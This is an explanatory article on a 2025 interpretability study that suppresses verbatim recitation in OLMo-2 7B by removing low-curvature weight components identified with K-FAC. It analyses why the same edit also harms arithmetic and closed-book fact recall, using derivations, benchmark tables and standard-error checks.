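# What removing memorized text by loss curvature reveals about arithmetic and fact recall in language models

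## How the edit finds and removes memorized text

In October 2025, Jack Merullo, Srihita Vatsavaya, Lucius Bushnaq and Owen Lewis, of the AI interpretability company Goodfire, rewrote six weight matrices in a language model, and the model stopped reciting most of the text it had memorized. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source. It kept almost all of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a text in the prompt.

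Recitation means reproducing a training passage word for word when given its opening words. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the company's plain-language account of the work, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a few words of its opening chapter heading. The usual way to stop a model from reciting is to collect the memorized passages and train the model not to reproduce them. The Goodfire researchers instead looked for a general mark that memorization leaves in the weights, so that they could remove passages nobody had listed.

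### Weights, layers and loss

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The main experiments used OLMo-2 7B, a model with about seven billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes both the model and its training text, so researchers can check whether a passage the model produces was in that text.

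Most of the weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. OLMo-2 7B passes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token through 32 layers, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for a pronoun can include information about a name earlier in the sentence. The MLP processes each token's vector separately.

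The MLP layer in this model has three matrices, where older designs had two. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) describes this change. The gate and up matrices each map the same 4,096 input numbers to 11,008 outputs, a width given in the model's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Each of these two matrices holds about 45 million weights. The layer applies a smooth nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the up matrix's output, so each gate entry scales one up entry. The down matrix then maps the product back to 4,096 numbers.

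Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers usually average loss over a large sample of text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 19 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 19 tokens.

Moving the weights a small distance $\delta$ in some direction means changing many of them at once in fixed proportions. At the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so such a move raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the second derivative of the loss in that direction, called the loss curvature. With $h = 100$, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, enough to severely damage a model. With $h = 0.01$, the same step raises it by 0.00005, a negligible amount. A low-curvature direction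 is one along which the loss, averaged over a large sample of text, barely changes.

### Sharp alone, flat on average

To recite a passage exactly, a model needs precise values for the weights that encode it. A small change to them in the wrong direction sharply raises the loss on that passage, which means the loss is highly curved there, but barely affects the loss on other texts. Suppose that one passage in a million has a curvature of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have none. The average is 0.001. A direction that every text uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, averages 1, which is a thousand times more. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument. Directions that many samples share add up in the average, while those specific to one sample are largely at right angles to each other,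 so their curvature is divided by about the size of the dataset. Memorized text should therefore be sought in the directions with the lowest average curvature.

The evidence that memorized examples have sharp curvature is slightly indirect. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) found high curvature for mislabeled and otherwise odd training images, which a network most likely has to memorize. But they measured how the loss curves as the input image changes, while the edit depends on how it curves as the weights change. The Goodfire researchers cite this work and consider the difference unimportant for their point, which is only that memorized examples are brittle. The other half of the argument, that directions used for memorization look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, follows from the averaging itself.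 It applies to anything that few texts use, so a direction that serves a rare but perfectly general skill would also have low average curvature.

### From activations and gradients to an edited matrix

Computing curvature directly is infeasible because the full set of second derivatives, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights. For a single gate matrix, that is about two million billion entries. The researchers instead used an approximation called Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC). *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced it as a way to train networks faster.

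K-FAC exploits the way a matrix takes part in a prediction. For each token, the matrix $W$ receives a vector of activations $a$ from the part of the network before it. After the prediction, a backward pass gives a gradient $g$, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the matrix's outputs. The gradient for the weights themselves is the product $g a^\top$. Take an input pattern $v$ and an output pattern $u$, both vectors of length 1, and move $W$ a little in the direction $u v^\top$, so that it produces more of $u$ whenever it sees $v$. The curvature along this direction is approximately

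$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u\cdot g)^2\,(v\cdot a)^2\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over tokens. In words: how strongly the input contains $v$, times how much the loss cares about $u$, both squared. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with the product of two averages,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u\cdot g)^2\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[(v\cdot a)^2\right].$$

Two much smaller tables are now enough: the activation covariance $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, with 4,096 rows and columns, and the gradient covariance $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, with 11,008. (Neither is strictly a covariance, because the mean is not subtracted.) Together they hold about 138 million numbers.

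Martens and Grosse call this replacement "a major approximation" that is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions, though in their tests it captured the coarse structure of the true matrix. For rarely used directions, it predictably underestimates the curvature. Suppose that an input pattern and an output pattern both matter only on the same one token in 10,000. The true average contains the factor 1/10,000 once, but K-FAC multiplies two averages that each contain it, so its estimate is 10,000 times too low. Rarely used directions therefore rank even closer to the bottom than they would in an exact calculation, whether they store a passage or do something else.

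To make the edit, the researchers first run the model forward and backward over a sample of its training text and accumulate $A$ and $G$ for each matrix they mean to change. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a third party's public reproduction of the code, lists about 20 million tokens for this step. They then compute the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$. The eigenvectors of $A$ are input patterns that vary independently, and the eigenvalue $\mu_j$ of each is its average squared strength. The eigenvectors of $G$ are output patterns, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that measure how much the loss depends on each.

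With the eigenvectors as the columns of $U_A$ and $U_G$, the weight matrix becomes

$$C = U_G^\top\, W\, U_A .$$

The matrix $C$ is $W$ written in new coordinates. Its entry $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly $W$ turns input pattern $j$ into output pattern $i$. Each such pair gets the score $\lambda_i\mu_j$, its estimated curvature. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs until the kept scores add up to 60% of the total score, which they call curvature mass or energy. They set every other entry of $C$ to zero, convert the result back into ordinary coordinates with $W_{\text{edited}} = U_G\,C_{\text{kept}}\,U_A^\top$, and do not retrain the model afterward.

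The curvature calculation needs no list of memorized text because its loss doesn't depend on the token that actually came next. For the backward pass, the researchers instead draw a token at random from the model's own predicted probabilities and treat it as the correct answer. The Fisher information matrix, which K-FAC estimates, requires this sampling because it measures how much the model's predictions shift when the weights change. Any ordinary text can therefore serve as input. The researchers did use known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how strongly, so the procedure as a whole had some supervision.

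### A two-by-two example

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that the sampled text gave these tables:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both tables have the same eigenvectors here, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. For $A$ the eigenvalues are 5 and 3, so inputs in which both numbers rise together are the stronger pattern. For $G$ they are 3 and 1. In the new coordinates

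$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{with scores}\quad \begin{pmatrix}3\times5&3\times3\\1\times5&1\times3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}15&9\\5&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores add up to 32, and 60% of that is 19.2. The top pair reaches 15, and the next brings the sum to 24, so the edit keeps those two and zeroes the entries 2 and 3 in the bottom row. Turning back gives

$$W_{\text{edited}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\2.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

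For an input of length 1 along the stronger pattern, the edit reduces the output's length from 4.47 to 4. Along the weaker pattern, it reduces the length from 3.16 to 1. As intended, the edit shrinks the output much more for the less common kind of input.

In this example, the edit discarded a quarter of the curvature mass but 43% of the matrix's squared size (13 out of 30), because the score ignores how large each entry of $C$ is. By the formula $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, zeroing the entry 3 should raise the loss by $\tfrac12\times3\times3^2=13.5$, while zeroing the entry 1, which the edit kept, would have raised it by only 4.5. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* proposes an alternative score that also multiplies by the squared entry, $\lambda_i\mu_j|C_{ij}|^2$, but gives no results for it.

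### Settings

In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers edited the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25 and left the down matrices and all of attention unchanged. The six edited matrices hold about 270 million weights, roughly 4% of the model. To find a setting that suppressed recitation without hurting general performance too much, they tried thresholds from 60% to 90% of curvature mass on sets of up to three layers from the early, middle and late parts of the network. They chose 60%, the harshest threshold they tried.

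It is harder to tell how much of the weights this removes, because the published settings give the share of curvature mass kept but not the share of weight norm (the overall size of the matrix's entries) removed, and the public reproduction doesn't report it either. That share could be large. In trained networks, a few directions usually carry most of the curvature and a great many carry almost none, so the discarded 40% may be spread over most of the 45 million pairs in each matrix. The edited matrices do keep their full rank, so no input pattern disappears entirely. In the small example, the rank fell to one only because two dimensions leave so little room.

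The size of the edit matters because curvature is a local measurement, which predicts only the effect of small changes to the weights. Setting components to zero may change the weights a lot. Bernstein and colleagues, who make similar edits to small networks, raise this concern about their own procedure. They suggest that a large change in the weights may still have little effect on what the network computes, since networks have many "soft" directions in which this is true, but they leave the question open.

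### What happened to recitation

To measure recitation, the researchers searched Dolma, the model's training text, for 112-token passages. They kept those where the model, reading the first 64 tokens, ranked the correct token first at each of the remaining 48 positions. (One sentence of their paper swaps the two lengths.) Removing near-duplicates left 1,000 passages. They used half to choose the settings and the other half as the test. In its explainer, Goodfire describes the test passages as text that the edit had already used, but according to the paper's appendix, which is more specific, the two halves were separate.

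A second test used 512 famous historical quotations that the model could finish from memory. The model had to supply only the last eight tokens of each, and the quotations were not used to choose the settings.

The table gives the share of passages that each version of the model still completed with no wrong tokens. The figures in brackets give the share that were at least three-quarters correct. The perplexity figures come from a separate sample of ordinary text.

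| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages | Historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% (100%) | 99.9% (100%) | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% (8.8%) | 16.1% (23.8%) | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% (11.0%) | 60.0% (79.0%) | 23.59 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0% (6.8%) | 17.5% (30.4%) | 22.49 |

Exact matching is a strict test, since one wrong token in 48 counts as forgetting, but the bracketed figures show that the edited model usually gets more than an occasional word wrong. After the curvature edit, it reproduced fewer than one in eleven training passages with at least three-quarters accuracy. The gap between 3.4% and 16.1% is not good evidence that quotations are much better protected, because eight tokens leave fewer chances for error than 48 do.

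BalancedSubnet (BSN), a comparison method, learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model forgets a chosen list of passages. It suppressed other training passages nearly as well as the curvature edit did, but it left intact 60% of the quotations, which differ from anything on its list. The curvature edit uses no such list, and its effect carried over to the quotations. This is the best evidence that the flat directions hold something memorized passages have in common.

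The edit in the last row suppressed recitation about as well without using loss or curvature. It used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components and ranks them by size, to choose which components to cut from a single layer. Recitation seems fragile enough that more than one kind of cut will disrupt it. On the smaller OLMo-2 1B, the curvature edit worked better on quotations, leaving 27.7% compared with 39.6% for SVD. Curvature had a clearer advantage in image models trained with deliberately wrong labels, where it was better than SVD at restoring correct answers.

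When the edited model fails to recite a passage, its output tends to seem fluent and close to the original. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, it still produces Privet Drive but places the street in London. Given the witches' "Double, double toil and trouble," it repeats the phrase in a loop. It correctly recites the preamble to the US Constitution and the sentence about the quick brown fox. BSN's output on memorized prompts, by contrast, is often just the word "measure" repeated over and over.

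The edit did make general prediction worse. Perplexity rose 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84, or about 0.18 in average loss, so the edit removed some things the model needs to predict ordinary text. The memorized passages may not be gone, either. When the researchers varied the position of the prompt, in a stress test from earlier work on memorization, the average stretch of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They don't claim to have erased anything permanently, and they expect that further training could bring memorized text back.

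### The four kinds of task

The researchers then gave the edited model a range of standard tests, most of which fall into four groups.

In closed-book fact retrieval, the model must supply a fact from its weights. For example, the prompt might contain only the question "What is the capital of France?" TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, is the best-known test of this kind.

In open-book fact retrieval, the prompt includes a text that contains the answer. The same question about France becomes open-book if the prompt includes an encyclopedia article on the country. The researchers made an open-book version of TriviaQA by adding the relevant Wikipedia page, so they could compare closed-book and open-book retrieval on similar questions.

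Logical reasoning covers problems that the model can solve using the information in the prompt, with little outside knowledge and no calculation. In one example, the model has to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. In another test, the model has to apply the rules of an invented language, which are explained in the prompt.

The fourth group, math, consists of tests heavy in arithmetic. The simplest, which the researchers generated, shows five solved examples and then asks for sums and differences of two-digit numbers, such as 47 + 38. The group also includes GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in which a model must work out what to calculate before doing the arithmetic.

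The researchers compared groups with different starting scores by their retention, which is accuracy after the edit divided by accuracy before it. Retention for recitation was 3% on training passages and 16% on quotations. Math and closed-book retrieval lost far less accuracy than recitation, but clearly more than the other two groups.

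## Two explanations for the lost arithmetic and facts

The edit destroys recitation, which depends on stored text, and also impairs arithmetic and closed-book recall. On the lookup reading, this is because the model may also do arithmetic and recall facts by lookup, storing answers or partial answers for particular inputs instead of using one procedure that works for all of them. On the coarse-edit reading, arithmetic and recall suffer because the edit also removes or disturbs machinery unrelated to lookup.

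### Who holds what

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) posits that arithmetic and fact retrieval rely on "specialized directions in weight space," whether or not the model has memorized the individual problems and facts. This claim is weaker than the lookup reading, because a specialized direction is one that few inputs use, and it may either store answers or perform a general computation that is seldom needed. For arithmetic, the researchers suggest that a model of this size may have memorized the problems themselves or that exact calculation may need narrowly used directions, and they do not choose between the two. They "have to speculate" about why some tasks are more sensitive than others, and they concede that uncommon directions could hold "precise and sophisticated structure."

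Some of their other wording is closer to the lookup reading. In their conclusion, they write that the low-curvature components "chiefly underwrite recitation and brittle behaviors." In its explainer, Goodfire writes that the model's rule for a sum such as 30 + 60 appears to use parts that also serve memorized sequences, and compares this to people's use of multiplication tables in mental arithmetic. But a person who knows the tables still needs a procedure to work out 47 × 38, and losing either would ruin the answer. Goodfire also links low curvature to both memorized content and "other rarely-used patterns," and says the edit may be "heavy-handed."

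Other writers dropped these qualifications. Gülen (2025), in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*, reported "a clear separation" of memorization and reasoning, whereas the researchers describe a continuum. Kellogg, in the Bluesky thread *Surprising*, concluded that "Math requires a lot of memorization." Kellogg suggested that a misremembered shortcut early in a calculation spoils the steps after it, and guessed that a small model trained from scratch to rely on outside sources of knowledge would not need such shortcuts. This is a strong form of the lookup reading. But an early error spoils the later steps whatever its cause, so cascading mistakes don't show that the model was using memorized shortcuts.

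The coarse-edit reading starts from the researchers' own caveat about sophisticated structure.

### What a low-curvature direction might carry

At least four different things could lie along a low-curvature direction, and the sum 47 + 38 can illustrate all of them.

The direction might carry a memorized passage, which the edit is meant to remove. A model that had often seen "47 + 38 = 85" in training could recite the answer from memory.

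It might carry part of a table of partial answers. One entry could record that 7 plus 8 ends in 5, and another that a number in the forties plus one in the thirties is roughly 80. The model could combine entries to solve problems it had never seen. Goodfire mentions earlier work that found features in language models for adding numbers in specific ranges, which would be consistent with this explanation.

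It might encode part of a general procedure that is rarely used. For example, a rule for carrying digits in addition applies to every pair of numbers, but most text doesn't involve addition.

The direction might instead make a fine adjustment to the answer. Suppose the rest of the network puts the answer close to 85, and a small contribution along this direction makes it 85 rather than 84 or 86. Few other predictions depend on such small differences, so removing the contribution barely affects the average loss but makes the sum wrong. The direction could therefore have low curvature even if it were active on every token.

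Only the stored passage and the table are examples of lookup. Facts are harder to classify. A model can't work out from the name "France" that the capital is Paris, so it has to store the connection somewhere. The disagreement is over whether the edit removed stored connections or damaged shared mechanisms that retrieve them.

### Four versions of the coarse-edit reading

The coarse-edit reading has four versions, which different experiments can test.

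The general-damage explanation holds that arithmetic and fact recall are the first abilities to fail under any damage this severe. The 20% rise in perplexity confirms that the edit did some broad harm. Researchers could test this explanation by damaging the model just as badly in a way that ignores curvature. BSN raised perplexity slightly more than the edit did and hurt arithmetic less, but it is an imperfect example of such a test because it switches off individually chosen weights, a very different kind of damage.

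According to the rare-use version, the edit removes some directions because the model seldom uses them on ordinary text. The edit could then damage arithmetic even if the model does it by a general method.

In the low-tolerance version, the loss comes partly from how the tests work. One wrong digit fails an arithmetic item, and a word problem usually requires every step to be right. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%. Accuracy on a one-step task then falls to 96% of its original level, and accuracy on an eight-step task falls to 72%. The answer format also matters. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of questions before an edit and 40% after. If it has to write out its answers, it keeps 67% of its original score. If the questions are true-or-false and it guesses when it doesn't know, its score falls from 80% to 70%, so it keeps 88%. The Boolean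 problems among the logic tests have only two possible answers, so guessing could hide some damage there. But the closed-book and open-book versions of TriviaQA require the same kind of answer, so a strict format can't by itself explain why the edit harmed one more than the other.

According to the location explanation, the losses depend on where the researchers made the edit. They changed only MLP layers 23 to 25 and left attention, which can retrieve an answer from elsewhere in the prompt, unchanged. If the model completes arithmetic and recalls facts in late MLP layers but relies mainly on attention to read a supplied text, any heavy cut to those layers would harm arithmetic and closed-book recall while sparing open-book retrieval. The same edit elsewhere might have harmed different abilities.

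### The rare-use argument in numbers

The edit's score for a direction combines how often the model uses it with how much it matters each time.

Suppose the model uses one direction on every token, with a curvature of 0.2 each time, so its average curvature is 0.2. The model uses another direction on only one token in 1,000, with a curvature of 50, so its average is 0.05. The edit removes the rare direction first because its average is lower, even though it matters 250 times more on the tokens where the model uses it. That direction could hold the answer to a single sum or a rule that works for all sums.

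By the formula $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, removing a component of size 0.5 along the rare direction raises the loss by 6.25 on each token that needs it. This makes the correct token about 500 times less likely. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by only 0.006, which raises perplexity by about 0.6%. The formula is reliable only for small changes, so these figures show only the rough scale. A model can therefore lose a rare skill almost completely with little effect on its perplexity.

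A direction that the model uses on every token, with a curvature of 0.05, would get the same score as the rare one, so the edit could remove a fine adjustment that is always active.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found the same effect while studying training methods, in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. In their simple example, each class of training data has its own weights and its own loss. All the losses have the same curvature, and the overall loss is their average, weighted by how often each class occurs. The curvature of the overall loss along a class's weights is therefore proportional to that class's frequency. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the 10,000th most common word is 1,000 times rarer than the tenth. In this example, the curvature for the rarer word would also be 1,000 times lower, even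 though both words are equally easy to learn on their own.

A similar link also appeared in a simple classifier trained on synthetic data. Curvature was unrelated to class frequency at the start of training, but the two became correlated as the classifier learned. These results are about rare classes, such as uncommon words, while a skill such as addition may involve many different words, but the averaging works the same way for both.

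### How K-FAC exaggerates the effect

The size of K-FAC's underestimate for rarely used directions follows from its definition. (This is a derivation, not a measurement on OLMo-2.) Take an input pattern $v$ and an output pattern $u$, and suppose that on a fraction $p$ of tokens, $(v\cdot a)^2=\alpha$ and $(u\cdot g)^2=\beta$, while both are zero on all other tokens. The true average is then $p\,\alpha\beta$, but K-FAC's estimate is

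$$(p\beta)(p\alpha)=p^2\alpha\beta.$$

For the rare direction in the example, $p$ is 1/1,000 and $\alpha\beta$ is 50, so the true average is 0.05 and K-FAC's estimate is 0.00005. If the model uses the common direction equally strongly on every token, K-FAC's estimate for that direction is correct, at 0.2. The common direction therefore scores 4 times as high as the rare one under the true average, and 4,000 times as high under K-FAC. To match the common direction's score, the rare one would need a curvature of 200 on its own tokens under the true average, and 200,000 under K-FAC.

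The size of the error depends on how often the two patterns matter on the same token. Suppose each matters on one token in 100, and both matter on one token in 200. K-FAC multiplies 1/100 by 1/100 and gets 1/10,000, so its estimate is 50 times too low. If the two never matter on the same token, the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC still gives the pair a positive score.

Memorized passages are usually rarer than any skill, so K-FAC underestimates their curvature even more. This probably helps the edit find them. But the underestimation also makes the edit remove skills that are common enough to be kept under an exact curvature ranking but not under K-FAC's.

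The derivation assumes that a rare skill has its own input and output patterns. In practice, K-FAC's eigenvectors may mix those patterns with others, and the edit may then remove only part of the skill. Bernstein and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model, weak but useful features can blend into memorized noise, so removing the noise also removes useful information.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, also criticize K-FAC because it can't represent weights that rarely activate and rarely receive large gradients. They compared several approximations on small networks that classify handwritten digits and found that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues accounted for most of the error.

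George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) give a correction in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures $\mathbb{E}[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2]$ directly for each pair. They prove that no other scores for those pairs approximate the full curvature matrix more closely. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), the correction takes one extra pass over the data. Repeating the curvature edit with corrected scores would replace $p^2$ with $p$ and show how much of the damage to arithmetic comes from the approximation. The remaining factor of $p$ comes from averaging, so the correction would not solve the basic rare-use problem.

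Merullo and colleagues acknowledge numerical instability in the smallest eigenvalues of their curvature estimate, but they say it doesn't affect the edit. The $p^2$ error is a separate problem that does affect the edit, because it changes the ranking used to decide what to remove.

### What damage can show about function

The curvature edit resembles a lesion study, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. If damage harms task A and spares task B, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. This is weak evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms, because task A may be harder and so suffer first from any damage. A double dissociation adds a different kind of damage that harms B and spares A.

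In a classic example, the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient who could repeat back only one or two digits but had normal long-term memory. People with amnesia can often repeat a string of digits but can't form lasting memories. So the difference can't be just that one ability is harder than the other.

The four groups of tests show a single dissociation. To show a double dissociation, researchers would also need an edit that harms logic or open-book retrieval and spares arithmetic and closed-book recall. That result would be strong evidence against the general-damage explanation, but it would not establish the lookup explanation.

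Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, illustrate the difficulty with an early microprocessor, a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated it running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game.

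The chip's transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call the apparent discovery of Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors "grossly misleading," even though one of each would make a double dissociation. Likewise, the directions that the edit removed may not store sums, even if arithmetic needs them.

Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. The two-digit sums in the Goodfire tests are closer to a single repeated operation than GSM8K's word problems are.

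### What each explanation predicts

The lookup reading and the rare-use version are the hardest to tell apart, and both may be true. A stored answer to one sum is rarely used because it serves only that sum. But they predict different results if researchers collect the curvature statistics from text full of arithmetic.

Suppose one token in ten of this text is the answer to a two-digit sum, all 8,100 pairs of numbers are equally common, and each direction has a curvature of 50 when the model uses it. A general procedure used for every sum would have an average curvature of 5, so the edit would probably keep it. An entry for one of the 100 pairs of last digits would average 0.05, and a stored answer to one particular sum would average 0.0006. If arithmetic survived the edit after this change to the sample, that would suggest the model uses a widely shared procedure. If arithmetic still failed,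 the model might be using a large table of separate answers, but the result would also fit a fine adjustment with little effect on the loss.

The table gives predictions for each explanation on its own. Several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup reading | Particular sums and facts fail while similar ones survive, with rare items failing more often | Sums that need the same rule fail together, however common each one is |
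| General damage | Any equally severe edit harms arithmetic and closed-book recall first | An equally severe edit spares them and harms other abilities |
| Rare use | The edit harms any skill that is rare in the sampled text, even one known to be general | General skills survive no matter how rare they are in the sample |
| Low tolerance for error | Wrong answers are close to the right ones, and longer calculations lose more accuracy | Answers are far off, or one-step problems suffer as much as long ones |
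| Location | Other heavy cuts in layers 23 to 25 do similar harm, while the same edit elsewhere harms different abilities | The same abilities suffer wherever researchers make the edit |

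## Benchmark results before and after the edit

Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B on standard benchmarks before and after the edit. They report that the edited model retained 95–106% of its accuracy on logical reasoning, 93–99% on open-book questions, 74–86% on closed-book questions and 66–74% on math, compared with 3–16% on recitation.

Those ranges cover only the tests the researchers plotted. Their appendix gives raw scores for a wider set of tests, including scores for the same model after BSN.

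| Test | Task | Before | Curvature edit | Retention | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro math | Multiple-choice math | 23.4% | 15.8% | 68% | 22.6% |
| PopQA | Facts, closed-book | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA-Open | Trivia, with an article | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% | 70.8% |
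| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 86.3% | 85.4% | 99% | 85.3% |
| OpenBookQA + fact | Science, with a relevant fact | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% | 88.4% |
| OpenBookQA | Science, without the fact | 80.4% | 80.0% | 100% | 79.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 75.1% | 73.1% | 97% | 72.2% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 77.2% | 75.5% | 98% | 76.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 mixed subtasks | 49.9% | 47.5% | 95% | 46.3% |
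| MMLU-Pro computer science | Multiple-choice questions | 26.1% | 26.3% | 101% | 25.1% |

The raw scores don't quite match the published ranges. For example, they put TriviaQA-Open at 95%, while the open-book range starts at 93%. The PopQA score before the edit is far higher than models of this size usually reach on the full test, so the researchers may have used an easier subset or a lenient scoring rule.

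TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison between recalling and reading. The edit lowered accuracy by 13.2 points when the model had no article and by 4 points when it had one. Before the edit, the model scored 2 points lower with the article than without it, but after the edit it scored 7.2 points higher with the article. So the original model may have answered many of the "open-book" questions from memory, and the edited model must have relied more on the text.

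The paper gives no raw score for the two-digit sums, but their retention must be 74%, the top of the math group's range. The group has three tests, according to the description of the chart in Kellogg's thread, and the other two, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro math, retained 66% and 68%.

This result fits poorly with the low-tolerance explanation, which attributes the losses to small errors that build up over many steps. A two-digit sum takes very few steps, yet the edited model still lost a quarter of its accuracy on such sums. If every calculation in GSM8K were equally fragile, a problem with two calculations would retain 55% of its accuracy and one with three would retain 41%. GSM8K as a whole retained 66%, so its calculations must usually be easier than the sums, or the worked solution must help.

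### Which subtasks lost accuracy

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of short tests that range from sorting words to spotting invalid arguments. The edit lowered the average score by only 2.4 points. Object counting fell 22.8 points and multistep arithmetic fell 17.6, which together account for 61% of the loss. The other 25 subtasks fell by an average of 1.0 point.

The table shows the subtasks that matter most for the argument. The fourth column gives the change divided by its standard error, which measures how much the change would vary by chance.

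| Subtask | Before | Curvature edit | Change in standard errors | Change in points | Change under BSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 5.2 | −22.8 | −16.8 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 5.0 | −17.6 | −2.0 |
| Navigation | 70.8% | 62.4% | 2.0 | −8.4 | −4.4 |
| Hyperbaton (adjective order) | 77.2% | 72.8% | 1.1 | −4.4 | −18.4 |
| Sports understanding | 84.0% | 83.2% | 0.2 | −0.8 | −17.6 |
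| Word sorting | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0 | 0 | −13.2 |
| Web of lies | 82.4% | 82.8% | 0.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Logical deduction (average of three) | 43.2% | 43.9% | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 1.3 | +4.8 | −0.8 |

Object counting and navigation both require the model to keep a running count, although they don't look like arithmetic exercises. In object counting, the model reads a list of possessions, some with quantities, and gives the total. In navigation, it reads a series of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. Boolean expressions can be as long and take as many steps to solve, but they contain no numbers.

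MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, shows a similar pattern. Math lost the most, at 7.5 points, followed by business at 5.7. Across math, business, chemistry and physics, which involve a lot of calculation, accuracy weighted by number of questions fell from 22.1% to 16.8%, so the model kept 76% of its original accuracy. Across psychology, law, history and philosophy, it fell from 30.8% to 30.0%, so the model kept 98%. Health and engineering, which are in neither group, fit the pattern less well. Health involves little calculation but lost 4.4 points, and engineering involves a lot but lost only 0.8. The engineering result may mean little, because the model scored only 15.4% before the edit, not far above chance on questions with up to ten options.

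Computer science accuracy rose from 26.1% to 26.3% after the edit, which is one more right answer on MMLU-Pro's 410 computer science questions. Merullo and colleagues point out that computer science held steady while math fell, but the standard error is about 3 points, so the edit could have made the model several points worse at computer science without the test showing it.

### How much could be chance

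Most of the BIG-Bench Hard scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per subtask. If a model's accuracy is $p_1$ before the edit and $p_2$ after it, the standard error of the difference on $n$ questions is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For Boolean expressions, with $p_1 = 0.764$ and $p_2 = 0.812$, this gives a standard error of 3.65 points, so the gain of 4.8 points is about 1.3 standard errors. Even if the edit had no effect on any of the 27 subtasks, two or three would probably show a gain that large. For multistep arithmetic, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the loss of 17.6 points is 5 standard errors, which is far too large to be due to chance.

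The formula is only approximate here because it treats the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, when both versions of the model answered the same ones. A better test would use only the questions where the result changed, since the standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of their number. The researchers didn't publish results question by question, but the totals limit how many could have changed. On multistep arithmetic, the number of right answers fell from 73 to 29, a loss of between 4.4 and 6.6 standard errors. On Boolean expressions, it rose from 191 to 203, a gain of between 1.2 and 3.5. The arithmetic loss is therefore too large to put down to chance however many results changed, but the claim that the edit improves logical reasoning is less secure because the Boolean gain could be chance.

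### Tests the model was already failing

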